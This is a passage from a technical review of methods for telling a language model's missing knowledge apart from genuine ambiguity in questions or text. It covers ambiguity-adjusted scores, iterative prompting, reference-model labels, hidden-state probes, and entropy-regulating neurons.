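The model's answers either add nothing to the entropy over readings or can mislead about how ambiguous a question is. If each reading leads to one answer and no two readings share an answer, the clarification term of Hou and colleagues equals the entropy over readings. If the model gives the same answers under every reading, the term is zero, however unclear the question is. For example, a model asked when *The Office* ended may give the same year for the British and American versions because it knows only the American one. If two clarifications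 mean the same thing but their wording changes the model's answers, the term is above zero even for a question with only one reading.

The first experiment kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, smaller models were worse at detecting ambiguity by up to 4.2 points of AUROC. The supposedly aleatoric term therefore depended on what the answering model knew. Replacing this term with the entropy over readings significantly reduced the correlation with the epistemic term in 62 per cent of 32 comparisons.

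The new method improved detection only slightly. Averaged over three benchmarks, its best version had an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. The improvement was largest on requests for database queries, where one reading of a request can be written as many different correct queries. On AmbigQA the two approaches were almost tied, at 0.670 and 0.667, though the new one generated far fewer tokens.

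Nahum and colleagues exclude fully specified questions with several valid answers from their method's scope. The method would give the *Frozen* question zero entropy over readings, which correctly indicates that the question needs no clarification. But this doesn't show whether the 0.63 nats of entropy in the model's answers come from missing knowledge.

Probes may offer a quicker way to find unclear questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe to separate clear medical questions from vague ones, such as whether a person can take ibuprofen for pain, with no details about the person or the pain. The system asks for clarification when the probe detects a vague question, and the paper reports an average accuracy gain of 9.48 per cent. But a language model wrote the vague versions by editing clear exam questions, so the probe may partly detect the editing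 rather than the vagueness. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise the same concern about another study that compared original questions with rewritten ones.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a direct test for missing knowledge, called iterative prompting. They tell the model that a certain answer is possible, then ask the question again. The idea is that a model will tend to follow the suggestion if it is guessing, but will not be swayed if it knows the facts.

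The score is the mutual information between successive answers. Suppose a model splits evenly between "head" and "tail" for the Swahili word "kichwa", and repeats either answer with a probability of 0.9 when the prompt suggests it. The score is then 0.37 nats. A model that answers Elsa with a probability of 0.67 whichever princess the prompt suggests scores zero, even though its entropy is 0.63 nats. The proof that no function of $p$ can track the KL divergence does not rule this method out, because the method also uses the model's response to a changed prompt.

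The method depends on an assumption about how models react to suggestions. A model that knows both princesses might repeat Elsa because her name is in the prompt, or name Anna for variety. Either reaction raises the score even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. A model with a firm false belief may ignore the suggestion and score zero.

The results suggest that the assumption often fails. Tomov and colleagues found that iterative prompting on Gemma 3-12B had a concordance of 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.60 on MAQA and 0.66 on AmbigQA. This was 0.05 higher than semantic entropy on MAQA and no higher on AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well the two methods predicted correctness on Qwen3-14B. On AmbigQA, iterative prompting had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.014, almost the same as random, while semantic entropy had 0.421. On TriviaQA, iterative prompting had 0.204 and semantic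 entropy had 0.641. The two teams used different models and measures, so the results do not show why iterative prompting did so much worse on TriviaQA in the second test.

### Correcting the score for ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues keep existing uncertainty scores but interpret them differently for ambiguous questions. They train a classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous. In one version of their method, two small neural networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, predict errors from the uncertainty scores, and the classifier's estimate determines how much weight each gets. In the other, a single network predicts errors, and the estimated ambiguity shifts its output up or down.

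With Qwen3-14B, the version with two networks raised the prediction–rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. But these gains probably don't come from ambiguity alone. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's estimates with the actual ambiguity labels, the ratios rose only to 0.471 and 0.673. The difference is clearer for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, where the ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates but fell to 0.196 with the labels. The classifier's estimates seem to have contained other information about errors, perhaps from the additional uncertainty features it could use.

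Ambiguity labels can help in another way on their yes-or-no questions about disputed facts. With the actual labels, the ratio of semantic entropy rose from 0.086 to 0.968. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct for every ambiguous question, so the label alone is enough to tell that the answer is right. The test set also had only 100 questions.

The results with actual labels on AmbigQA and TriviaQA better show how much knowing about ambiguity helps predict errors. When the error predictor used semantic entropy alone, the labels added 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA. When it used all six uncertainty scores, they added 0.02 and 0.001. Even these figures may be too high, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their networks' settings using the same questions on which they reported results.

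## A larger model as the reference, and what hidden states add

A small model can be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact or because the text could continue in many ways. Measuring missing knowledge by KL divergence requires the true distribution, which nobody has for ordinary text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) uses a much larger model in its place. Where the small model is unsure and the large one is nearly certain, the paper counts the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge.

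In their example, the text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has few natural continuations, while "Vänern is" has many. Suppose a small model splits its probability evenly among four tokens after each text, so its entropy is 1.39 nats both times. After the longer text, a large model might give "Sweden" a probability of 0.99 and have an entropy of about 0.06 nats. After the shorter text, its entropy might be as high as the small model's.

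In principle, this comparison also handles variation in wording and questions with several correct answers. If the next word could be "computer" or "PC", or if Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, a large model with accurate probabilities also splits its probability between them, so the comparison does not count the small model's entropy as missing knowledge.

### How the labelling works

Ahdritz and colleagues measure entropy in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Converted to nats, their main procedure is:

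1. Run both models over the same existing text and compute their entropies at every position.
2. Keep the positions where the small model's entropy is between 1.39 and 2.08 nats.
3. Label a position as missing knowledge if the large model's entropy is below 0.14 nats. Label it "aleatoric-like" if the large model's entropy is within 0.07 nats of the small model's. Discard all other positions.
4. For each possible preceding token, discard positions at random from the larger class until both classes are about equally common.

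They then train a probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state, so the finished probe can run without the large model.

Steps 2 and 4 deliberately make the task harder. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without step 2 a probe could do well just by reading the small model's entropy. Within the narrow band, the correlation is negligible. Step 4 removes the shortcut of recognizing tokens, such as a full stop, after which many next tokens are usually plausible for any model.

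The small and large models came from the same family in each pair. The training text for the main probes was Wikipedia articles that people had created after the LLaMA models' training data ended. Ahdritz and colleagues then tested the probes, without further training, on program code, European Parliament proceedings and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These are the AUROCs for separating the two classes with linear probes on a middle layer, with the best threshold on the small model's entropy for comparison:

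| Small and large model | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

For the pair of LLaMA 7B and 65B, the probe classified 85 per cent of the Wikipedia positions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 72 per cent on code, 70 per cent on the Parliament proceedings and 80 per cent on Stack Exchange. The hidden state therefore contains information that the entropy lacks, and much of it carries over to other kinds of text.

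Discarding the intermediate positions in step 3 makes these scores higher than they would be in use. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept those positions and put the boundary at 0.69 nats, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83. Using equal classes also overstates how well the method would work in use, because positions where only the large model is confident are rare in real text. A small neural network that predicted the large model's entropy on unbalanced text found only 14 per cent of the positions below 0.69 nats, although 70 per cent of the positions it flagged were flagged correctly.

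### When the larger model is a poor reference

The accuracy of the labels depends on the large model. If both models lack a fact, both have high entropy, and the position gets the same label as one with many good continuations. Ahdritz and colleagues call the aleatoric-like class a catch-all for this reason. The rule also does not check whether the large model's most likely token is correct. If the large model were confident in a popular misconception, the rule would label a small model's justified uncertainty as "missing knowledge".

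Memorisation causes a similar error. A large model that has memorised a passage is nearly certain of every word in it, even an adjective that the writer could easily have replaced. The small model's uncertainty about that adjective then looks like a lack of knowledge. Using recent Wikipedia articles reduces this risk, though a new article can still quote old text.

Replacing the 30B reference with the 65B one hardly changed the results. Probes trained on the 30B model's labels also predicted the 65B model's labels, with an AUROC of 0.87. This shows that the two references agree, but models from one family share training data, so they may lack the same facts.

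An equation from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, helps to explain when comparing entropies is valid. Let $X$ be the preceding text, $Y$ the next token and $q_X$ the model's distribution for that token. The equation applies to a fully calibrated model, meaning that among all the places where the model makes exactly the same prediction, each token appears as often as predicted. For such a model,

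$$\mathbb{E}_X[H(q_X)] = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

The left side is the model's average entropy. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains for a perfect predictor, and the last term is the information about the next token that the text contains but the prediction misses. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the same for every model, so the difference between two calibrated models' average entropies equals the difference in the information they miss. If the small model averages 2.0 nats and the large one 1.7, the small model misses 0.3 nats more per token.

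This equality holds for averages over a body of text but need not hold at a single position, where Ahdritz and colleagues apply their labels. It also fails when a model is not calibrated. Suppose post-training has sharpened a large model's output distribution so much that it always answers the *Frozen* question with Elsa. Its entropy on that question is then zero, so the rule would label a small model's split between Elsa and Anna as missing knowledge. That label would partly reflect how post-training changed the shape of the large model's distribution.

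A larger reference model still has an advantage over an ensemble of small models. If all the members are too small to learn a pattern, they may agree while missing it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty. As models got larger in the families they tested, this part shrank faster than the disagreement between members, so ensembles detect a smaller share of the missing knowledge in small models than in large ones.

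Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also use the KL divergence from a reference model to the model under test to estimate missing knowledge. This measure depends on which tokens each model favours, unlike a comparison of entropies. They used web text from August 2026 to limit memorisation.

Researchers can also avoid the need for a reference model by choosing questions whose type is known in advance. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this with pairs of prompts from a database of facts, for example one asking which country Stockholm is in and another asking for any place in Sweden. They could not produce a diverse enough set. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) instead combines 100 factual questions with 100 that have no correct answer, for instance because they are about people who do not exist. However, a probe could separate these groups by recognising invented names, without detecting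 anything about the model's knowledge.

### Testing the small model with its own suggestions

Ahdritz and colleagues also propose an unsupervised method, the In-Context Learning Test, which needs neither a large model nor a trained probe:

1. Take the small model's most likely next tokens after a passage.
2. For each of these candidates, build a prompt from the passage, the candidate, a marker for the start of a new document, and the passage again.
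3. Compute the entropy of the small model's next-token distribution after each prompt.
4. Use the lowest of these entropies as the score. A low value counts as a sign of missing knowledge.

The idea is that a model will copy a suggested token if it lacks a fact, but not if it has learned that the text can continue in many ways. In a toy experiment, a language model with about 100 million parameters learned this behaviour. Each training question began with a digit that indicated whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. After training, the model copied answers from its prompt when the question had a fixed answer and ignored them when the answer was random.

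On real text, the test performed much worse than the probes. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy. With LLaMA 30B as the small model and 65B as the reference, the test's AUROC was 0.61. On Pythia models, it was 0.53 to 0.54, little better than guessing, because those models tended to repeat text from the prompt.

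The prompt's details also matter. Removing the document marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison. Replacing the likely candidates with random tokens lowered it only to 0.61, so part of the signal seems to come from a general tendency to copy. Iterative prompting relies on a similar assumption about suggestions, and its results were also uneven.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits Ahdritz and colleagues with showing that hidden states can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without labels. This claim calls for caution because their successful probes used labels from a larger model. Their method without labels uses the model's output distributions and had only moderate success.

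### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Computing semantic entropy requires several extra answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. For each training question, they generate one greedy answer and store the hidden states, then compute the discrete semantic entropy from ten more answers sampled at a temperature of 1. The probe can be trained without knowing the correct answers, so any suitable set of questions will work.

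The probe is a linear classifier, so the entropies have to become two classes, high and low. The boundary $\gamma$ is the value that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma} \left[ \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2 \right]$$

Here $H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and the two barred terms are the class averages. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0 nats, the boundary falls between 0.3 and 1.6.

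Kossen and colleagues tried probes on every layer at two token positions, the last token of the question (before the model had generated anything) and the last token of the answer. On short answers, the probes at the end of the answer predicted the high or low label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, generally higher in later layers. The probes at the end of the question were only slightly worse, so the hidden states already contain much of the information before the model starts to answer. For longer answers, the best layers were more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly predict the next token.

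For their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues combined five adjacent layers that performed well. For Llama 2 7B, these were the last five of its 32 layers. They compared how well the resulting probes and probes trained directly on whether the model's answers were correct could detect wrong answers, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and the biomedical questions of BioASQ.

On new questions from the question set used for training, neither kind of probe was clearly better. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probes, depending on the model and answer length. On other question sets, the semantic entropy probes did better by 0.022 to 0.105. They still did not match semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

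Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may learn that the model is usually right about the geography questions in one set, which may not help with another. A semantic entropy probe could rely on a similar shortcut, and they found a likely example in BioASQ. Many of its questions are yes-or-no, and their answers can have at most 0.69 nats of semantic entropy if they form two clusters. A probe that detected this format would predict entropy well without detecting the model's uncertainty about the answer. This may explain why even the early layers of Llama 2 7B gave very high scores on BioASQ.

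### What a successful probe has learned

A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information related to the label. That information could be about the model's uncertainty, but it could also be about the topic, the type of question or the difficulty. Several controls help to tell these apart:

- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly reassigned labels. On new data it should have an AUROC of about 0.5, and a higher score would point to a flaw such as overlap between the training and test data.
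- **Text-only baselines.** A classifier predicts the label from the text without using the model's later layers. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may only be reading surface features of the text.
- **Output-only baselines.** These use scores from the model's outputs, such as token entropy, to check whether hidden states add anything.
- **Transfer.** A test on another kind of text removes cues that work only in the training set, but not cues that both sets share.
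- **Causal intervention.** Researchers change the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads and check whether the model's answers become more or less varied. This tests whether the model uses the information.

The two studies ran these controls:

| Control | Ahdritz and colleagues | Kossen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | No | No |
| Text-only baseline | Preceding token alone, and a probe on layer 1 | No |
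| Output-only baseline | Small model's entropy | Sampled semantic entropy, string entropy, answer probability and P(True) |
| Transfer | From Wikipedia to three other kinds of text | From one question set to the others |
| Causal intervention on hidden states | No | No |

The preceding token alone gave an AUROC of 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B, so the probe was not relying on that token. In the other text-only check, the first layer of Pythia 1.4B already contained enough information to separate the classes, although a middle layer did better. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the first-layer result as a rough upper limit on what shallow cues in the text can achieve, so such cues may explain a good part of the probe's success.

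Their probe may be useful even if it relies on surface cues. The positions where only the large model was certain tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A probe could detect that a date comes next and that only one date can be right, without detecting whether the model has learned that date. But the selection step keeps only positions where the small model's entropy is high, and high entropy at a position with one right continuation suggests missing knowledge.

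Kossen and colleagues changed the model's input rather than intervening on its hidden states. Giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised its accuracy from 26 to 78 per cent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. The questions stayed the same, so their topic and format cannot explain the drop. However, the probe might have responded to the presence of a relevant passage rather than to the answer in it, and relevant passages without the answer would have tested this.

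In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), Gemma-3-12B-Instruct wrote the text and the probes used the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This setup is close to a text-only baseline because Qwen had no access to Gemma's hidden states. A probe on Qwen's last layer had an AUROC of 0.71 on biographies like those in training and averaged 0.60 on text from outside the training distribution. The probe must have used features of the text, the difficulty of the subject or what Qwen had learned about it. A probe on the writing model's hidden states could use the same kinds of information.

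### Predicting the whole spread of answers

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, predict more than a high or low label. They sample 32 answers to each training question and convert them into embeddings. A small network reads the hidden state at the last token of the question and learns to predict where in the embedding space the answers will fall. Its prediction $q$ is a density made up of several bell-shaped distributions. The uncertainty score is the order-2 Rényi entropy of this density:

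$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(z)^2 \, dz$$

Here $z$ is a point in the embedding space. The integral is the continuous version of the collision probability. It has an exact formula for this kind of density, so the score requires no sampling after training.

The study used seven newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Ministral and SmolLM3 families, so it also serves as a test of semantic entropy probes on more recent systems. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, using open-ended versions of the MMLU questions:

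| Score | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from 32 answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of 32 sampled embeddings | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Predicted density | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the predicted density detected errors slightly better than the sampled spread it had learned to predict. Phillips and colleagues think this is partly because the sampled spread is zero whenever all the answers agree, even if they are wrong, while the network still gives such questions different scores. The network may have smoothed out sampling noise or learned which kinds of question are difficult. If it learned difficulty, its advantage comes from measuring something other than the spread of the model's answers.

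In another experiment, Phillips and colleagues used the density to separate a model's answer to a question from a random answer to another question, with an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.989. When they used it to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC was only 0.519 to 0.616. The density may therefore reflect the type of answer, favouring countries when the question asks for a country, but give little indication of whether the model has picked the right one.

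The method worked better for some models than others, mainly depending on how well the network could predict the sampled spread. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking that prediction on separate questions before using the method. A network trained on TriviaQA and tested on MMLU, or the reverse, had an average AUROC only 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained and tested on the same dataset.

### Newer models and questions with several answers

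Results from newer models partly support the case for semantic entropy probes. In the table above, the probe reaches 0.759 on TriviaQA from a single hidden state, but correctness probes do better on both sets, by 0.012 and 0.051. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) finds the two kinds of probe nearly tied on BioASQ, but the semantic entropy probe does worse on every measure on MedicalQA. Sampled semantic entropy beats both probes on both sets. These comparisons don't test whether semantic entropy probes transfer better to new question sets, which was the main advantage Kossen and colleagues reported.

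In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) read hidden states without training a probe. They ask the model whether it can answer a question, apply its final output step at many layers and token positions, and average the resulting probabilities of "Yes". For Phi-3-mini, the other layers added little. The average had an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA, versus 0.649 for the last layer and token alone, and 0.607 versus 0.613 on the science questions of SciQ, but it did slightly better on the prediction–rejection ratio. They studied only questions with clear-cut answers.

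A semantic entropy probe predicts semantic entropy, so even a perfect probe could not distinguish a split between two correct answers, such as Elsa and Anna, from a guess between a right and a wrong answer. The density used by Phillips and colleagues has a similar problem. In one of their examples, an underspecified prompt had a much higher entropy than a precise one. Like semantic entropy, the probes can also miss confident errors.

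The labels of Ahdritz and colleagues avoid the problem with several correct answers if the large model's probabilities are accurate, but the probes that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict KL divergence did poorly on questions with several answers. The two results are compatible because the studies differed in both data and task. Ahdritz and colleagues could draw on a Wikipedia set of about 18.5 million tokens and trained their probes to separate two extreme classes, while Tomov and colleagues had a few hundred to a few thousand questions and trained theirs to predict a continuous quantity. A fair test would train a probe on a larger model's labels, with as much data as Ahdritz and colleagues had, and apply it to questions known to have several correct answers.

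Training a probe directly on ambiguity is not a good substitute. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on the ambiguity labels of 1,000 AmbigQA questions outperformed an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, while probes trained on a model whose knowledge the researchers had artificially impaired did so in 11. The paper warns that a probe trained on ambiguity may learn to recognise only aleatoric uncertainty.

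## Neurons that change entropy without changing the prediction

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Halving all three logits changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and raises the entropy to 1.02 nats. The ranking stays the same, so greedy decoding picks the same token. Doubling the sampling temperature has the same effect, but a person sets the temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that language models also rescale their own logits, by an amount that varies from one position in the text to the next.

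### How a model can shrink its own logits

Two steps turn the last layer's hidden state into logits. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state $x$ to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns a factor $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each entry. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has no offset and does not subtract the mean. In both versions, a longer vector means a larger divisor.

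The second step multiplies the result by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that the matrix maps about a dozen directions of the hidden state almost to zero, although a matrix with this many outputs could preserve all 768. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. When the directions are sorted from most to least stretched, the factor is close to zero from about the 755th on. The null space of a matrix contains the vectors that it maps exactly to zero, so these directions together form an effective null space.

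A vector in the effective null space hardly affects the logits directly, but it makes the hidden state longer. If the rest of the hidden state has length 1 and the model adds a perpendicular vector of length 1.73 in the effective null space, the total length becomes 2 by Pythagoras' theorem. Normalisation then divides by twice as much, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0.

This example ignores the offset $\beta$, which the layer adds after the division, so $\beta$'s contribution to the logits does not shrink with the rest. The added vector may also lie partly outside the effective null space. Either effect can change which token ranks first when the top two logits are nearly equal.

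### Finding the neurons

Each layer of these models has a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 whose output weights were unusually large but barely affected the logits. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so weights that stay large probably do something useful.

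Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer, where a neuron's output goes straight to the final normalisation. They looked for output weights $w$ with a large norm and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The variance is the right thing to measure because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons by these criteria, and all six wrote almost exclusively into the effective null space.

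### Separating the two routes

An ablation experiment tested whether these neurons work through normalisation. The researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average over a sample of text (mean ablation) and recorded how much this changed the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The average absolute change is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in the normalisation layer at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For example, if the loss changes by 0.010 in the first run and 0.002 in the second, normalisation accounts for 80 per cent of the neuron's effect.

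On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of the six entropy neurons differed greatly, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma. Most of the effect in those models therefore comes from something other than rescaling.

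Training methods may explain part of the variation. Two versions of Pythia 160M differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In the version with dropout, the directions that had little effect on the unembedding matrix's output had even less, so the matrix had a more pronounced effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that this makes entropy neurons more likely to form.

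### Shifting the output towards common tokens

When the context gives a model little information about the next token, the model can give each token a probability close to its overall frequency in text. The same paper describes a second class of neurons, called token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from these frequencies. The main experiments used Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so the frequencies could be counted. When that model's entropy was higher, its distribution tended to be closer to the token frequencies.

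These neurons change the logits directly, along a direction given by the logarithm of each token's frequency minus the average logarithm. Suppose this direction is −1, 0 and 1 for the three tokens in the first example. Adding half of it to logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are the same as when normalisation halves the logits, so the entropy is again 1.02 nats. Adding one and a half times the direction gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking but leaves the entropy at 1.02 nats. So this mechanism, unlike pure rescaling, can change the prediction.

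To identify the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated them with and without restoring the logits' component along the frequency direction. Restoring it removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect. One neuron suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones, which brought the output closer to the tokens' overall frequencies. They infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

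### Removing normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one block at a time, and kept training the model so that it could adapt. As a control, they gave other copies the same amount of training but left normalisation in. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.764 nats without normalisation and 2.739 in the control, so the model lost little of its ability.

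The same three neurons stood out in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without normalisation. Ablating all three in the original lowered the entropy by over 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. The effect was smaller in the control. In the model without normalisation, the ablation had no measurable effect on either, even though the neurons still had large weights and wrote into the effective null space.

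Part of this result follows from algebra, because a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero cannot affect the logits when the divisor is fixed. The experiment also shows that the extra training did not give these neurons another way to influence the output.

GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without normalisation. Its average entropy fell by about 12 per cent, from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, which was roughly four times the fall when the researchers ablated the three neurons. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalisation, but the losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. Silencing these neurons therefore explains only part of the effect of removing normalisation.

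The largest model, GPT-2 XL, doesn't fit the pattern well. Its entropy was 2.381 nats without normalisation and 2.358 in the control, so removing normalisation did not make it more confident than the control. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect to that in smaller models. They write that confidence increased, but they probably mean that entropy rose, since higher confidence means lower entropy and entropy fell in GPT-2 Medium too.

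### When the prediction does change

Entropy neurons can also change the model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, then repeated the start of the sentence for them to complete. When the statement was that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5 completed the sentence with "English". After the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons, it wrote "Japanese".

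Such changes were rare. When the researchers ablated entropy neurons, Phi-1.5 switched to the false statement on 0.4 per cent of the prompts it had answered from its stored knowledge, compared with 0.2 per cent when they ablated random neurons. On prompts where its answer had matched neither source, it switched 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. The paper reports corresponding figures of 2 per cent for Pythia-1.4B, 3.3 per cent for GPT-2 and 6.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, because ablating roughly one in ten random sets of neurons changed at least as many answers as ablating the entropy neurons.

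Rescaling alone cannot explain the changes in Llama-3-8B, because RMSNorm has no offset and dividing all the logits by the same number preserves their order. The neurons must also have changed the logits directly, at least slightly. Unlike in GPT-2, the neurons in Llama-3-8B that wrote most into the effective null space had smaller output weights than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues did not use a large norm as a criterion.

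### A separate dial or learned confidence

If some neurons can change a model's entropy without changing its evidence for each token, then part of any entropy score may reflect only the shape of the distribution. But the size of that change may depend on what the model has learned about how often its predictions go wrong in a given kind of context. In that case, the extra entropy is a meaningful warning that the prediction may be wrong.

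Stolfo and colleagues favour this second interpretation and describe the neurons as a way of hedging. When they capped the activation of the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model's top token was correct but rose where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron had limited the resulting loss. They found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B.

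Anything that flattens a distribution produces this pattern, so it doesn't show that the neurons detect likely errors. Halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 nats if the first token is correct and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third is correct. If the second token is never correct, halving reduces the average loss only when the first is correct less than 73 per cent of the time. The neurons encode learned information about confidence only if they flatten the distribution more where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

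Mean ablation gives better evidence. It leaves a neuron's average contribution in place and removes only the variation from token to token. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss rose when Baroni and colleagues ablated any one of the three neurons this way, so the variation must have helped somewhat in predicting text.

The small change in loss does not count against the hedging interpretation, because loss changes little when the logits are scaled slightly away from their best setting. Suppose the correct token is the first, second or third with the probabilities given by logits of 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying these logits by 1.1 lowers the entropy by 5.1 per cent but raises the average loss by only 0.25 per cent. Entropy would also change much more than loss if the exact scale of the logits did not matter much, so the 30-fold difference in GPT-2 Medium does not favour either interpretation.

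Repeated text provides evidence that a model can adjust its entropy partly independently of its prediction. Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. The model's entropy fell sharply during the repetition because it could copy. But the strongest entropy neuron became more active, and resetting its activation to its average from the first half of the input lowered the remaining entropy by up to 70 per cent. Copying was always correct in this test, so the entropy that the neuron added did not reflect a risk of error. In natural text with repeated phrases, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20 per cent.

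The signal seems to come from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. When the researchers made the most important of these heads attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they replaced that head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. Much of the neuron's response therefore depends on the fact that text is repeating, not on which token comes next.

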